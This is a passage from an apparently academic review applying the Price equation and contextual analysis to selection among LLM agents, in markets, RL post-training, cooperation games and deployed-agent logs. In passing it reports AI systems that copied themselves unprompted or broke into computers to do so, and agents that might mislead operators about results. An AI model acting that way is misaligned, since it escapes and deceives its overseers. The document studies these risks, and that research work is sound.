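| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The changes were statistically significant in both markets but not in the neutral condition. Late prompts in the accuracy condition told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. A late prompt in the token condition began "You are a silent calculator".

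Accuracy collapsed in the token condition although the market did not penalize mistakes. Agents that write out less working make more mistakes, and the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. In Sober's terms, selection for brief agents resulted in selection of inaccurate ones. A regression of fitness on accuracy alone would miss this distinction. If the regression also included token use, the slope for accuracy should be close to zero, since an agent's profit in this market depended only on how many tokens it used.

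### What the neutral condition separates

An agent's fitness in one round is 0 if the program removes it and 1 if it survives, plus 1 for each copy the program makes of it. Suppose two agents that each use 400 tokens go bankrupt, and the program replaces them with copies of two agents that each use 200. If the copies also used 200, average token use in the population of 20 would fall by 2 × (400 − 200)/20 = 20. But if the rewriting model tends to add instructions, the copies might use 230 tokens each, and the average would fall by only 17. The Price equation splits this change into a selection term of −20 and a transmission term of +3.

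Biologists can often assume that copying errors cancel out on average, but a language model that rewrites text may change it in consistent ways, such as making every prompt more thorough. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models rewrite programs repeatedly without selection. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the rewritings returned to a structure that had already appeared. Rewriting alone can therefore move a population in a particular direction, which an observer could mistake for adaptation.

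The neutral condition shows how far rewriting moves the population when success has no effect on copying. The program chooses at random which agents to remove and which to use as parents, so the selection term is zero on average, though chance can make it positive or negative in a single run. Any change that recurs across many runs must come from transmission.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points (p = 0.039, or 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). With only ten runs, the non-significant corrected result is weak evidence that rewriting is unbiased, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that rewriting may favour longer and more accurate work. They therefore compared each market's final round with the final round of the neutral condition, as well as with the market's own starting point. By this standard, they attribute three of the four market changes to selection.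 The exception is the rise in token use in the market that rewarded accuracy, where the final figure of 443 tokens was not significantly higher than the neutral condition's 383.

The difference between 94 and 67 does not show that selection added 27 points of accuracy. The ten neutral runs involved 480 replacements whose results entered the data, and the ten accuracy runs only 186, so bias had more opportunities to build up in the neutral condition. The parents also differed, and rewriting may have little effect on a prompt that already calls for careful working but a large effect on one that calls for silence. It would be more direct to compare each copy with its own parent, weighting the differences as the transmission term requires. Pilgrim and colleagues have published the prompts and transcripts, so anyone with access to the same model can rerun an old prompt on hundreds of new problems,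 whereas a field biologist cannot retest a dead animal.

An earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's (2024) *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had no such control. Agents donated to one another over ten generations. The half that earned more survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those that ran on GPT-4o. Either selection or a difference in how the two models revise the advice they read could have caused this. Vallinder and Hughes write that some populations developed norms that select for cooperators "at the group level", but each population was a single group, so there was no covariance between groups to measure.

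### Treating runs or lineages as groups

The market agents did not live in groups either, but a researcher could, for example, treat the ten runs of a condition as ten groups. Every run always has 20 agents, so its mean fitness is exactly 1 in every round and the between-group term is zero. This is soft selection, as in the two ponds. If the runs differ in average token use, contextual analysis would therefore give a group coefficient equal in size and opposite in sign to the individual coefficient.

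That coefficient reflects a real effect of an agent's companions on its chance of being a parent. An agent that writes 250 tokens may be among the five most profitable in a wasteful run but not in a frugal one. But every run must produce the same number of agents, so selection between runs can't occur. To allow it, the researchers would have to let successful runs supply founders for new ones, as Chuang and colleagues did when they combined bacterial cultures of different sizes.

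Agents can also be grouped by the founder they descend from. In the first round each founder is the only member of its lineage, so the Price equation attributes all selection to differences between lineages. In eight of the ten token runs, a single lineage took over before the end, and all selection after that was within it. The between-group share would fall from 100 per cent to zero, even though belonging to a lineage never helped or harmed an agent. These lineages are what Shelton and Michod call pseudo-groups.

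### Selection among a model's possible answers

Selection can also act inside a single model while developers train it. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for this process. The population is every possible pair of a prompt (here, the question put to the model) and an answer, with each pair weighted by its probability.

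The fitness of a pair, ω, is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. If an answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its fitness is 1.5. If there is only one other answer, its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so its fitness is 0.875. Average fitness is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. It is always 1 because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update.

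Let s be the score of a pair on some trait, such as agreeing with the user, T the average score, and Δs any change in the score of the pair itself. Because average fitness is 1, the Price equation becomes

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

If s depends only on the words of the prompt and the answer, the transmission term is zero, because the same words get the same score whichever version of the model produces them.

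Soubki and colleagues compared this formula with direct measurements. In one experiment, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When only 10 or 25 per cent were correct, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The sum of the covariances over training differed from the measured change in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than 0.033, on a scale where following every wrong suggestion would score close to 1.

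Another experiment tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity during 20 steps of training on mathematical word problems. The layers that produced these features stayed unchanged, which kept the transmission term at zero. The change the equation gave for each step correlated with the measured change at 0.98, with a regression slope of 1.02.

Soubki and colleagues tested whether a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate the formula's terms. This was not guaranteed, because one update can change the probability of a long answer by a large factor. The close match is not a successful forecast, since the formula is an identity and ω can be calculated only from the updated model. They describe the method as accounting and say that forecasting the rest of a training run would require further assumptions.

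#### Why the between-prompt term is zero

A natural choice would be to treat each prompt as a group whose members are the possible answers. Suppose a test has two equally common prompts and the trait is agreement with the user.

| Prompt | Answer | Trait (s) | Probability before | Probability after | Fitness (ω) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Agrees | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| First | Disagrees | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
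| Second | Agrees | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Second | Disagrees | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Agreement rises from 50 to 65 per cent. The probabilities of the answers to each prompt add up to one, so both prompts have a mean fitness of 1 and the between-prompt term is zero. The within-prompt term is the average of the changes within the two prompts, 0.1 and 0.2, and accounts for the entire change of 0.15. Contextual analysis gives b1 = 0.94 and b2 = −0.94, which split the change into an individual part of 0.234 and a group part of −0.084.

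The between-prompt term is zero for any update, because Soubki and colleagues measured traits on a fixed set of prompts. The answers to a prompt compete for a fixed total probability, which is the situation in which Thies and Watson prefer the Price equation. A between-prompt term could appear only if some prompts became more common, for example if users asked more questions of a kind that the model answered well. A small sample may still give a term slightly different from zero, because the average fitness of the sampled answers is rarely exactly 1.

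### Cooperation in groups of 4 and 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the biological problem than the experiments with arithmetic agents or answers to a prompt, which have no groups that could outgrow one another. Its agents play games in which groups with more cooperators can earn more.

Three models wrote strategies for each of three games, under either a "Collective" instruction to favour the group or a "Selfish" one to favour the individual. Each model then turned its strategies into code. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and every player receives an equal share of double the total contributed. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, the players harvest a resource that regrows more slowly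 if they take too much.

The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation the program formed random groups of 4 or 64 until every user had played at least four games of 20 rounds. Each user i then compared payoffs with one other user j, drawn at random from the whole population, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(πj − πi))

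Here πi and πj are the two users' total payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is the strength of selection, normally 1. A user copies someone with the same payoff half the time, and someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52.5 per cent of the time. Each user's attitude also had a 0.25 per cent chance of switching at random. Because users could copy anyone, attitudes from a successful group could spread through the population. If users had copied only members of their own group, selection would have been soft.

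The next table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0) to the highest (100).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

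Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective users remained common in small groups in the public goods and common-pool games. By chance, some groups of four contain only Collective users, and the high earnings in those groups could outweigh what Collective users lose to Selfish users in mixed groups. In their conclusion, they say without qualification that group selection "partially rescued cooperation" in these two games.

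#### What the payoffs imply

For one round of the public goods game, we can work out how large this effect would be if every player always contributed or never did. Let z be 1 for a contributor. The payoff is then 1 − z + 2Z, so b1 is −1 and b2 is 2. With Hamilton's variances for random groups, the parts are as follows, each as a multiple of Var(z):

| Method | Groups of 4: individual part | Groups of 4: group part | Groups of 64: individual part | Groups of 64: group part |
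|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | −1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.03 |
| Multilevel Price equation | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.98 | +0.02 |
| Neighbour approach | −0.5 | 0 | −0.97 | 0 |

The total is −0.5 in groups of four and −0.97 in groups of 64, so contributing declines in both, but more slowly in small groups. The Price equation and contextual analysis attribute part of the difference to group selection. The neighbour approach attributes the difference to the share of its own unit that a contributor gets back, which is half in a group of four and only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Both declines agree with Hamilton's result for random groups.

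Many of the simulated strategies cooperated only if enough others had cooperated in the previous round, so a cooperator may gain by keeping its companions cooperating. This explanation also works better in small groups, where one player makes more difference, and it does not require any group of four to consist only of Collective users.

Two of Willis and colleagues' robustness tests also bear on their claim. If payoffs had no effect on copying, random switching would give each attitude an average share of 50 per cent. Collective users' share of 40 per cent in the public goods game is below this neutral baseline, which implies that selection still worked against them. When the researchers raised β from 1 to 4, the share of Collective users in groups of four fell from 40 to 18 per cent in the public goods game and from 56 to 12 per cent in the common-pool game. If differences between groups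 had given Collective users a net advantage, stronger selection should not have reduced their share. At β = 4, most of the population in the common-pool game were Selfish users of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose strategies cooperated enough in small groups to raise welfare to 94.

The other test increased the minimum number of games per generation from 4 to 16. Willis and colleagues had expected more games to average out the luck of landing in a good group, which they describe as what multilevel selection acts on. The share of Collective users in small groups hardly changed, so lucky groups do not seem to have been essential. The between-group term could still have been positive, because playing more games does not change the average payoff of either attitude.

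#### Records that would test the claim

The simulation could settle much of this if it saved who was in the group for every game, along with each member's model, attitude, cooperation rate and payoff. It would also need to save who copied whom and which attitudes switched at random. The program could then calculate the between-group and within-group terms for each generation. For group selection to provide a partial rescue, the between-group term must be positive and offset more of the within-group loss in groups of 4 than in groups of 64.

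Each user plays in several groups, so the calculation should treat one user's part in one game as the unit and give it a proportional share of that user's copies. It should also include the user's model, because one model's Collective strategy can be less cooperative than another's. It should be run once with attitude as the trait and once with actual cooperation, since users labelled Selfish may account for much of the cooperation.

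One experimental test would be to change the program slightly so that it subtracts each group's average payoff from its members' payoffs before users compare them. Every group would then have the same average, so only differences within groups could affect copying. If Collective users became much rarer in groups of four but not in groups of 64, the differences between small groups had been supporting them.

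### One table or many

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared a population that forms one group with a population that forms many. They recorded games among five commercial models, in which six players together had to contribute 120 units or risk losing everything they had kept. They used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners.

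With only six agents, the whole population plays at one table and faces the same risk. The agent that contributes least therefore has the highest expected payoff, unless disaster is certain when the group fails. Selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often contributed nothing in the last round. When the probability of disaster was 90 per cent, the groups that selection produced reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if a model was chosen at random. With 30 agents at randomly mixed tables, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its fair share.

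Selection between tables, which requires more than one table, is one possible cause of the reversal. Huynh and colleagues point out that a larger population also changes which companions an agent meets and how chance affects the spread of a newcomer, and the winner already changed at seven or eight agents. Separating these influences would require the between-table and within-table terms.

### No measurement at two levels so far

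Pilgrim, Soubki, Willis, Huynh and their colleagues did not calculate those terms or regress fitness on both an agent's own trait and its group's trait. No one seems to have published a multilevel Price partition or contextual regression for a population of language-model agents. The most likely exception is *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026). Huynh and colleagues cite it for the finding that prompts collapse into defection under individual selection but stay prosocial under group selection. Like Muir's experiments with hens, such a comparison is good evidence that the rule for copying matters, but it does not by itself measure how strong selection is at each level when both operate together.

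*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) expands the Price equation into group and individual levels for learning algorithms. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), an analysis of AI governance, presents a two-level version for teams and firms. Its equation has a between-group and a within-group term but no transmission term, so it holds only if copies match their originals on average. The neutral runs suggest that the missing term could be large for agents whose prompts a language model rewrites.

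Some existing designs would suit one method better than another. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, the prompts of 50 agents evolve over 100 generations while the agents play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. There are no separate groups to compare, so the neighbour approach would fit best. In *C-Evolve* (2025), a method for improving sets of prompts that answer questions jointly, a prompt's fitness is the average performance of the groups it belongs to. All members of a group get the same credit for its answers, as both parents in a pair of flycatchers do for their young, so a useless prompt can spread if the others in its groups are good. Unlike the flycatchers, a prompt can belong to several groups in the same generation, so a researcher could estimate its contribution separately from those of the other prompts.

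## Testing for collective-level selection in records of deployed AI agents

Claims that AI may soon evolve mostly concern the agents that companies and hobbyists run on the internet. But unlike simulated agents, these deployed agents have no common copying rule, and their operators publish little about them. To test for collective-level selection among them, a researcher has to check whether group traits themselves affect fitness, since groups can also differ in fitness merely because they contain different individuals.

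### Who claims that it is happening

The best-known warning is *Evolvable AI*, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. They write that evolvable AI may soon emerge but do not claim that it already has.

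The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed in a published comment that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. His reason, given in *What Does AI Want?*, is that deployed language models lack the feedback loop that genes have. A gene can be said to have interests because its future frequency depends on its effects, whereas a model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so, but concedes that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

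Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, focuses more on people. He describes AI systems that never reproduce but mediate so much communication and decision-making that selection on humans comes to act at the level of the collective. He also imagines businesses that store their routines and knowledge in AI systems, copies of which could recruit new staff elsewhere and found businesses that resemble the original. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* states that his paper does not predict such a change.

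None of these works reports that collective-level selection is happening. The strongest wording is in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press summary of an earlier paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg. It lists social influence, feedback loops and growing dependence on AI as early signs, but all three could exist even if groups that depend on AI leave no more descendants than other groups. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studies how people's use of AI evolves, but only in a mathematical model and a simulation.

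Testing each claim also requires counting different things. Agents that copy themselves could evolve without any selection among groups. Testing Rainey's idea about human evolution would require counting children over generations. Testing his idea about businesses would require counting descendant businesses, which is how fitness is measured in multilevel selection of the second kind. Records of AI agents can be used to test a narrower claim about multilevel selection of the first kind, that agents leave more copies because of a trait of their team.

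### What a log has to record

| Entry | Why the calculation needs it |
|---|---|
| Every copying event and its parent | Fitness is the number of copies an agent leaves |
| What the copy received: weights, prompt, skill file or memory | Different parts can come from different parents |
| The trait of parent and copy, measured with the same test | The difference between them gives the transmission term |
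| The period for counting copies | An older agent has had more time to leave copies |
| Each agent's team at the start of the period | A researcher who draws up teams afterwards could choose the ones that fit the claim |

Agents that run on the same commercial model have the same weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. They can therefore differ only in their prompts, memory, tools and skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. If the company updates the model during the recorded period, every agent's behaviour may change at once. Without the model version in the log, this would look like a change that occurred during copying.

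Some agents also change without being copied. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite a system that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If such an agent keeps running, it counts as having one descendant, itself, and the whole revision belongs in the transmission term.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model an agent that writes several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. Suppose an agent with a trait of 0.6 writes variants with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and keeps only the last. If the log lists only that variant, the transmission term includes a rise of 0.3. If the log lists all three as copies, rewriting accounts for an average rise of 0.1 and selection among the variants for 0.2. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher has to use the same one for every agent. In Lo and Zhao's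 model, this kind of search adapts faster than natural selection when learning is effective enough, so rapid improvement is not evidence that successful agents leave more copies.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memory, tools, merged models and settings. They also want developers to check each system for five properties: the ability to replicate, lasting inheritance, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computers. The lineage records would show each agent's parents and what it inherited, but they might not include trait measurements from before and after copying or which agents worked together. A system could also have all five properties even if its agents' traits didn't affect how many copies they left.

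### Records that already exist

Three public sources come closest to such a log. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion website where AI agents write all the posts. GitHub stores software projects, including skill files, along with every saved change to them. Developers share models on Hugging Face, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied family trees of the models there.

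| | Moltbook archives | GitHub skill histories | Hugging Face family trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying events with a parent | None | Edits to a file, not copies | Yes, if the uploader names the parent |
| What a copy receives | Unknown | Text and scripts | Weights |
| Trait before and after | No | Before and after each edit | Only if someone tests both models |
| Period for counting copies | Dates, but no copies | Dates, but no copies | Possible from upload dates |
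| Teams fixed beforehand | Communities overlap | Projects could serve | No teams of agents |

#### Moltbook

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented between January and 6 October 2026, about 12 per cent of the registered accounts. They cite a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 and later fell by more than 90 per cent. If researchers measured fitness by continued activity, they might mainly be measuring when people lost interest in running their agents.

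*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) lists each agent's name, description, reputation score, owner's account and dates of activity, but records no parent. The archive's software keeps only the latest version of each profile, so a new description replaces the old one. Researchers could still use the owner's account to define groups before looking at the results. But agents with the same owner may also share a prompt, a budget and a schedule, and a group coefficient could reflect any of these.

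Communities on the site make poor groups because their memberships overlap. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that 27.9 per cent of agents were active in more than one community during the first 12 days. It also argues that nobody can tell from a post whether the agent acted on its own, because a hidden instruction from its operator could have produced the same words. We therefore cannot distinguish a breeder scenario from an ecosystem one by reading posts.

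Zerhoudi and colleagues came closest to detecting copying. They tracked when mentions of 47 capabilities, such as trading or software exploits, appeared in different communities. To test whether the mentions spread or arose independently, they shuffled the timestamps 1,000 times while keeping each agent in its own communities. Mentions of harmless and dual-use capabilities (those with both harmless and harmful uses) were clustered in time more than chance would explain, but mentions of risky ones were not. This is some evidence of spreading, but it does not identify who copied whom, and the researchers acknowledge that agents with similar prompts could produce the same pattern.

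They also calculate a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for diseases, using the formula R₀ = 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of agents mentioning any capability that mentioned the one being measured. For dual-use capabilities, f is 0.717, which gives 3.53. As they point out, the formula gives a number above 1 whenever at least one agent mentions the capability. A value above 1 is therefore not evidence that the capability is spreading.

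#### Skill files and models

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "evolution" to mean editing. The study collected 84,200 skills from 7,776 projects, with 750,898 saved changes. Each version of a file is replaced by one new version, so every version has a fitness of 1. Both selection terms in the multilevel Price equation are therefore zero, and all the change is counted as transmission.

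Selection could appear if developers copied some skills into other projects more often than they copied other skills. But Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only skills with more than three saved changes, so their data omit any skill that was never edited, however many projects copied it. A researcher could search the original 296,051 files for matching text and treat each project as a group. The oldest matching file would not always be the parent, because two projects may have copied a third that is no longer online.

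The family trees on Hugging Face have the opposite weakness. They record parents and descendants, but these are models rather than agents, so a tree does not change if a company downloads a model and runs a thousand agents on it. The trees also don't record which agents worked together.

### A log of four agents

Suppose a company has two teams of two agents. The trait z is the share of an agent's findings that it passes to its teammate. Over one week, the company's software makes eight copies of the agents and then shuts down the originals. A language model rewrites each copy's prompt, which raises that copy's z by 0.1.

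| Team | Trait (z) | Copies (w) | Trait of the copies | Team mean trait (Z) | Team mean fitness (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The mean trait is 0.5 among the originals and 0.625 among the copies, a rise of 0.125. Mean fitness is 2. Team A's average trait is 0.2 above the overall mean and its average fitness is 0.5 above, while team B is below both means by the same amounts, so the covariance between teams is 0.1. In each team the agent that shares more leaves one copy fewer, so the covariance within teams is −0.05. The transmission term is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Dividing each of these three terms by the mean fitness gives its contribution to the change in the mean trait.

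For contextual analysis, agents with 0.2 more of the trait within a team have one fewer copy, so b1 = −1/0.2 = −5. The slope between teams is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so b2 = 2.5 − (−5) = 7.5. Var(z) is 0.05 and Var(Z) is 0.04.

| Method | Individual or within-team part | Group or between-team part | Rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Price equation | −0.025 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.125 |
| Contextual analysis | −0.125 | +0.15 | +0.1 | 0.125 |

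Four fifths of the rise comes from rewriting, and the net effect of selection is just 0.025.

The figures also depend on whether the originals kept running. If they did, each would count as one more descendant of itself, with an unchanged trait, and the mean would rise by only 0.083.

A team can also affect what its members pass on. Suppose rewriting raises the trait by 0.16 in team A and leaves it unchanged in team B. The rewriting part is still 0.1 and both methods give the same selection parts as before, but the copies now inherit a difference that arose in their parents' teams. Neither method detects this difference from the number of copies, so a researcher should also report the average change from parent to copy for each team.

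### The test in four steps

#### Apply both methods

The researcher fixes the trait, the period and the teams before counting any copies, then applies both methods and reports each team's average output. In the log, selection between teams favours sharing and selection within teams opposes it, by both methods. If only the Price between-group term is positive, that term may be a cross-level by-product of selection on individual agents. If only the contextual-analysis coefficient b2 differs from zero, the teams may have equal average outputs.

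#### Shuffle the team labels

Four agents can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. The between-team parts for these divisions are 0.05, 0 and −0.025. The observed value, 0.05, is the highest, but one random division in three would match it. Six agents can be divided into three pairs in 15 ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Eight agents can be divided into four pairs in 105 ways, which is enough in principle for a result to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

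To test b2, the researcher has to swap agents with the same trait value, but no two agents in this log share one. In a larger log, the researcher could swap agents with nearly equal values. If agents work in several teams, the shuffle should preserve how much each agent does. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, do this for Moltbook by keeping each agent's number of comments and randomizing only the communities where it posts them.

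#### Compare with copying at random

If the software had picked a parent at random for each of the eight copies, team A would have produced five or more of them 36 per cent of the time, the same probability as getting at least five heads in eight coin tosses. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between the teams.

A company could measure this baseline by choosing the parents of a few copies at random, as in the neutral runs of the arithmetic market. Here the trait would still rise by 0.1 on average because of rewriting. The researcher should compare each part of the change with its baseline, not just the total change in the mean. For example, if the within-team part were −0.05 instead of −0.025, it would cancel the between-team part, and the mean would rise by 0.1, as it does with random copying.

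#### Reassign agents to teams at random

Two explanations fit the log exactly. An agent may leave more copies when its teammates share, in which case w = 0.75 − 5z + 7.5Z. Or team A may have a larger computing budget, so that its members leave 6 − 5z copies and members of team B leave 3 − 5z, regardless of who their teammates are.

Suppose the company makes the agents with 0.6 and 0.4 change places and leaves both budgets where they are. The explanations now predict different average numbers of copies:

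| Agent | Team after the change | Copies before | Copies if sharing matters | Copies if the budget matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.4 | A | 1 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.6 | B | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | B | 2 | 2.75 | 2 |

The agents that stayed give the clearest evidence because they have new teammates but the same budget. Their numbers should change only if teammates affect them.

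One exchange could still give a misleading result by chance, so the company would have to assign many agents to many teams at random. It would also have to decide whether agents keep their memory when they move, because an agent that brings its old team's notes may still benefit from its former teammates. Running the experiment both with and without the old notes would measure this effect.

### Copies that do not fit the simple log

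#### Copies in another team

A copy counts toward its parent's team even if it works in another team. Suppose one of team A's five copies starts work in team B, so that each team hosts four. If the log lists only where copies run, both teams appear to have a mean fitness of 2, and the between-team part falls from 0.05 to zero.

An existing agent can also replace its own prompt with one from another team. The log should then record that the old prompt ended and that the agent supplying the new one gained a copy.

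#### Several parents

Developers can merge two models, and an agent can combine two prompts. Suppose a new prompt combines those of the agents with trait values of 0.8 and 0.2, and its own value is 0.5. If each parent gets credit for half a copy, the weighted change from the parents' values is half of −0.3 plus half of +0.3, which is zero. If the first parent gets three quarters of the credit, the weighted change is −0.15, and the contribution to selection rises by 0.15. The total stays the same, but the researcher could shift change between the selection and transmission terms by adjusting the shares. The plan should include the rule for dividing credit, such as the proportion of text from each parent.

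#### Operators who choose what to copy

Both methods work the same way whether a person, a program or the agent itself decides to make a copy. But Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about who controls the copying, since he regards today's systems as fully domesticated. A log can address this disagreement if it records who started each copy. An agent's fitness is then the number of copies that people ordered plus the number that it made itself, and the covariance between fitness and the trait splits into the same two parts.

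Suppose that every agent in the invented log copied itself once and operators ordered the other four copies: one of the agent with 0.8, two of the agent with 0.6, none of the agent with 0.4 and one of the agent with 0.2. The agents' own copying contributes nothing to selection because it does not vary. All the selection within and between teams comes from the operators, as in a breeder scenario, even though the agents made half of the copies themselves.

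This division can still miss indirect influence. If an operator orders copies of agents that misled it about their results, the log would record those copies as human choices. Müller and colleagues worry about such cases because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected on appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding the genetics. A researcher could measure how often each agent misreports its results and test whether that rate predicts how many copies people order.

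#### Teams of people and agents

*From Firms to Computation* extends the multilevel Price equation to teams of people and AI agents. The extended equation has one within-team term for people and one for agents, plus terms that pair the fitness of one kind with the performance of the other. These terms do not add up to the whole within-team covariance. In a team of one person and one agent, for example, they are all zero because each kind has only one member, but the whole within-team covariance is positive if the agent performs better and leaves more successors than the person.

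For an exact division, the extra term must instead be the product of four quantities: the fraction of people, the fraction of agents, the difference between people and agents in mean fitness, and their difference in mean performance. The researcher still needs a measure of fitness that makes sense for both, such as how many people and how many agents the company assigns to the same work a year later.

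### What would support or refute the claim

Four results together would be strong evidence for collective-level selection on sharing. First, teams with more sharing would leave more copies per member, by a margin rarely seen when labels are shuffled or copying is random. Second, the coefficient b2 would be positive. Third, after random reassignment, the same agents would leave more copies when their new teammates shared more. Fourth, teams that had more sharing because of the reassignment would leave more copies per member in total.

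The last result is needed to rule out soft selection, in which teammates affect how many copies an agent leaves but all teams leave the same number per member.

The claim of collective-level selection would fail for that trait and population if randomly formed teams left the same number of copies per member regardless of their average trait value, and the number of copies an agent left did not depend on its teammates. The experiment would need enough teams to detect an effect size the researcher chose in advance. A log with few copying events, or an experiment with four agents, would provide too little data to refute the claim.

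For selection between teams to continue, the teams would also have to stay different. In the invented log, they stay different if every copy works in its parent's team, with new averages of 0.78 in team A and 0.37 in team B. Testing Rainey's idea about businesses would require an additional record of which teams founded new teams and whether the new teams resembled their founders more than they resembled other teams.

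A negative result would not refute Müller and colleagues, who claim only that evolvable AI may emerge. They also argue that governments should act before the danger is obvious. Boudry objects that such precaution can do more harm than it prevents, as he thinks it did with nuclear energy, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.
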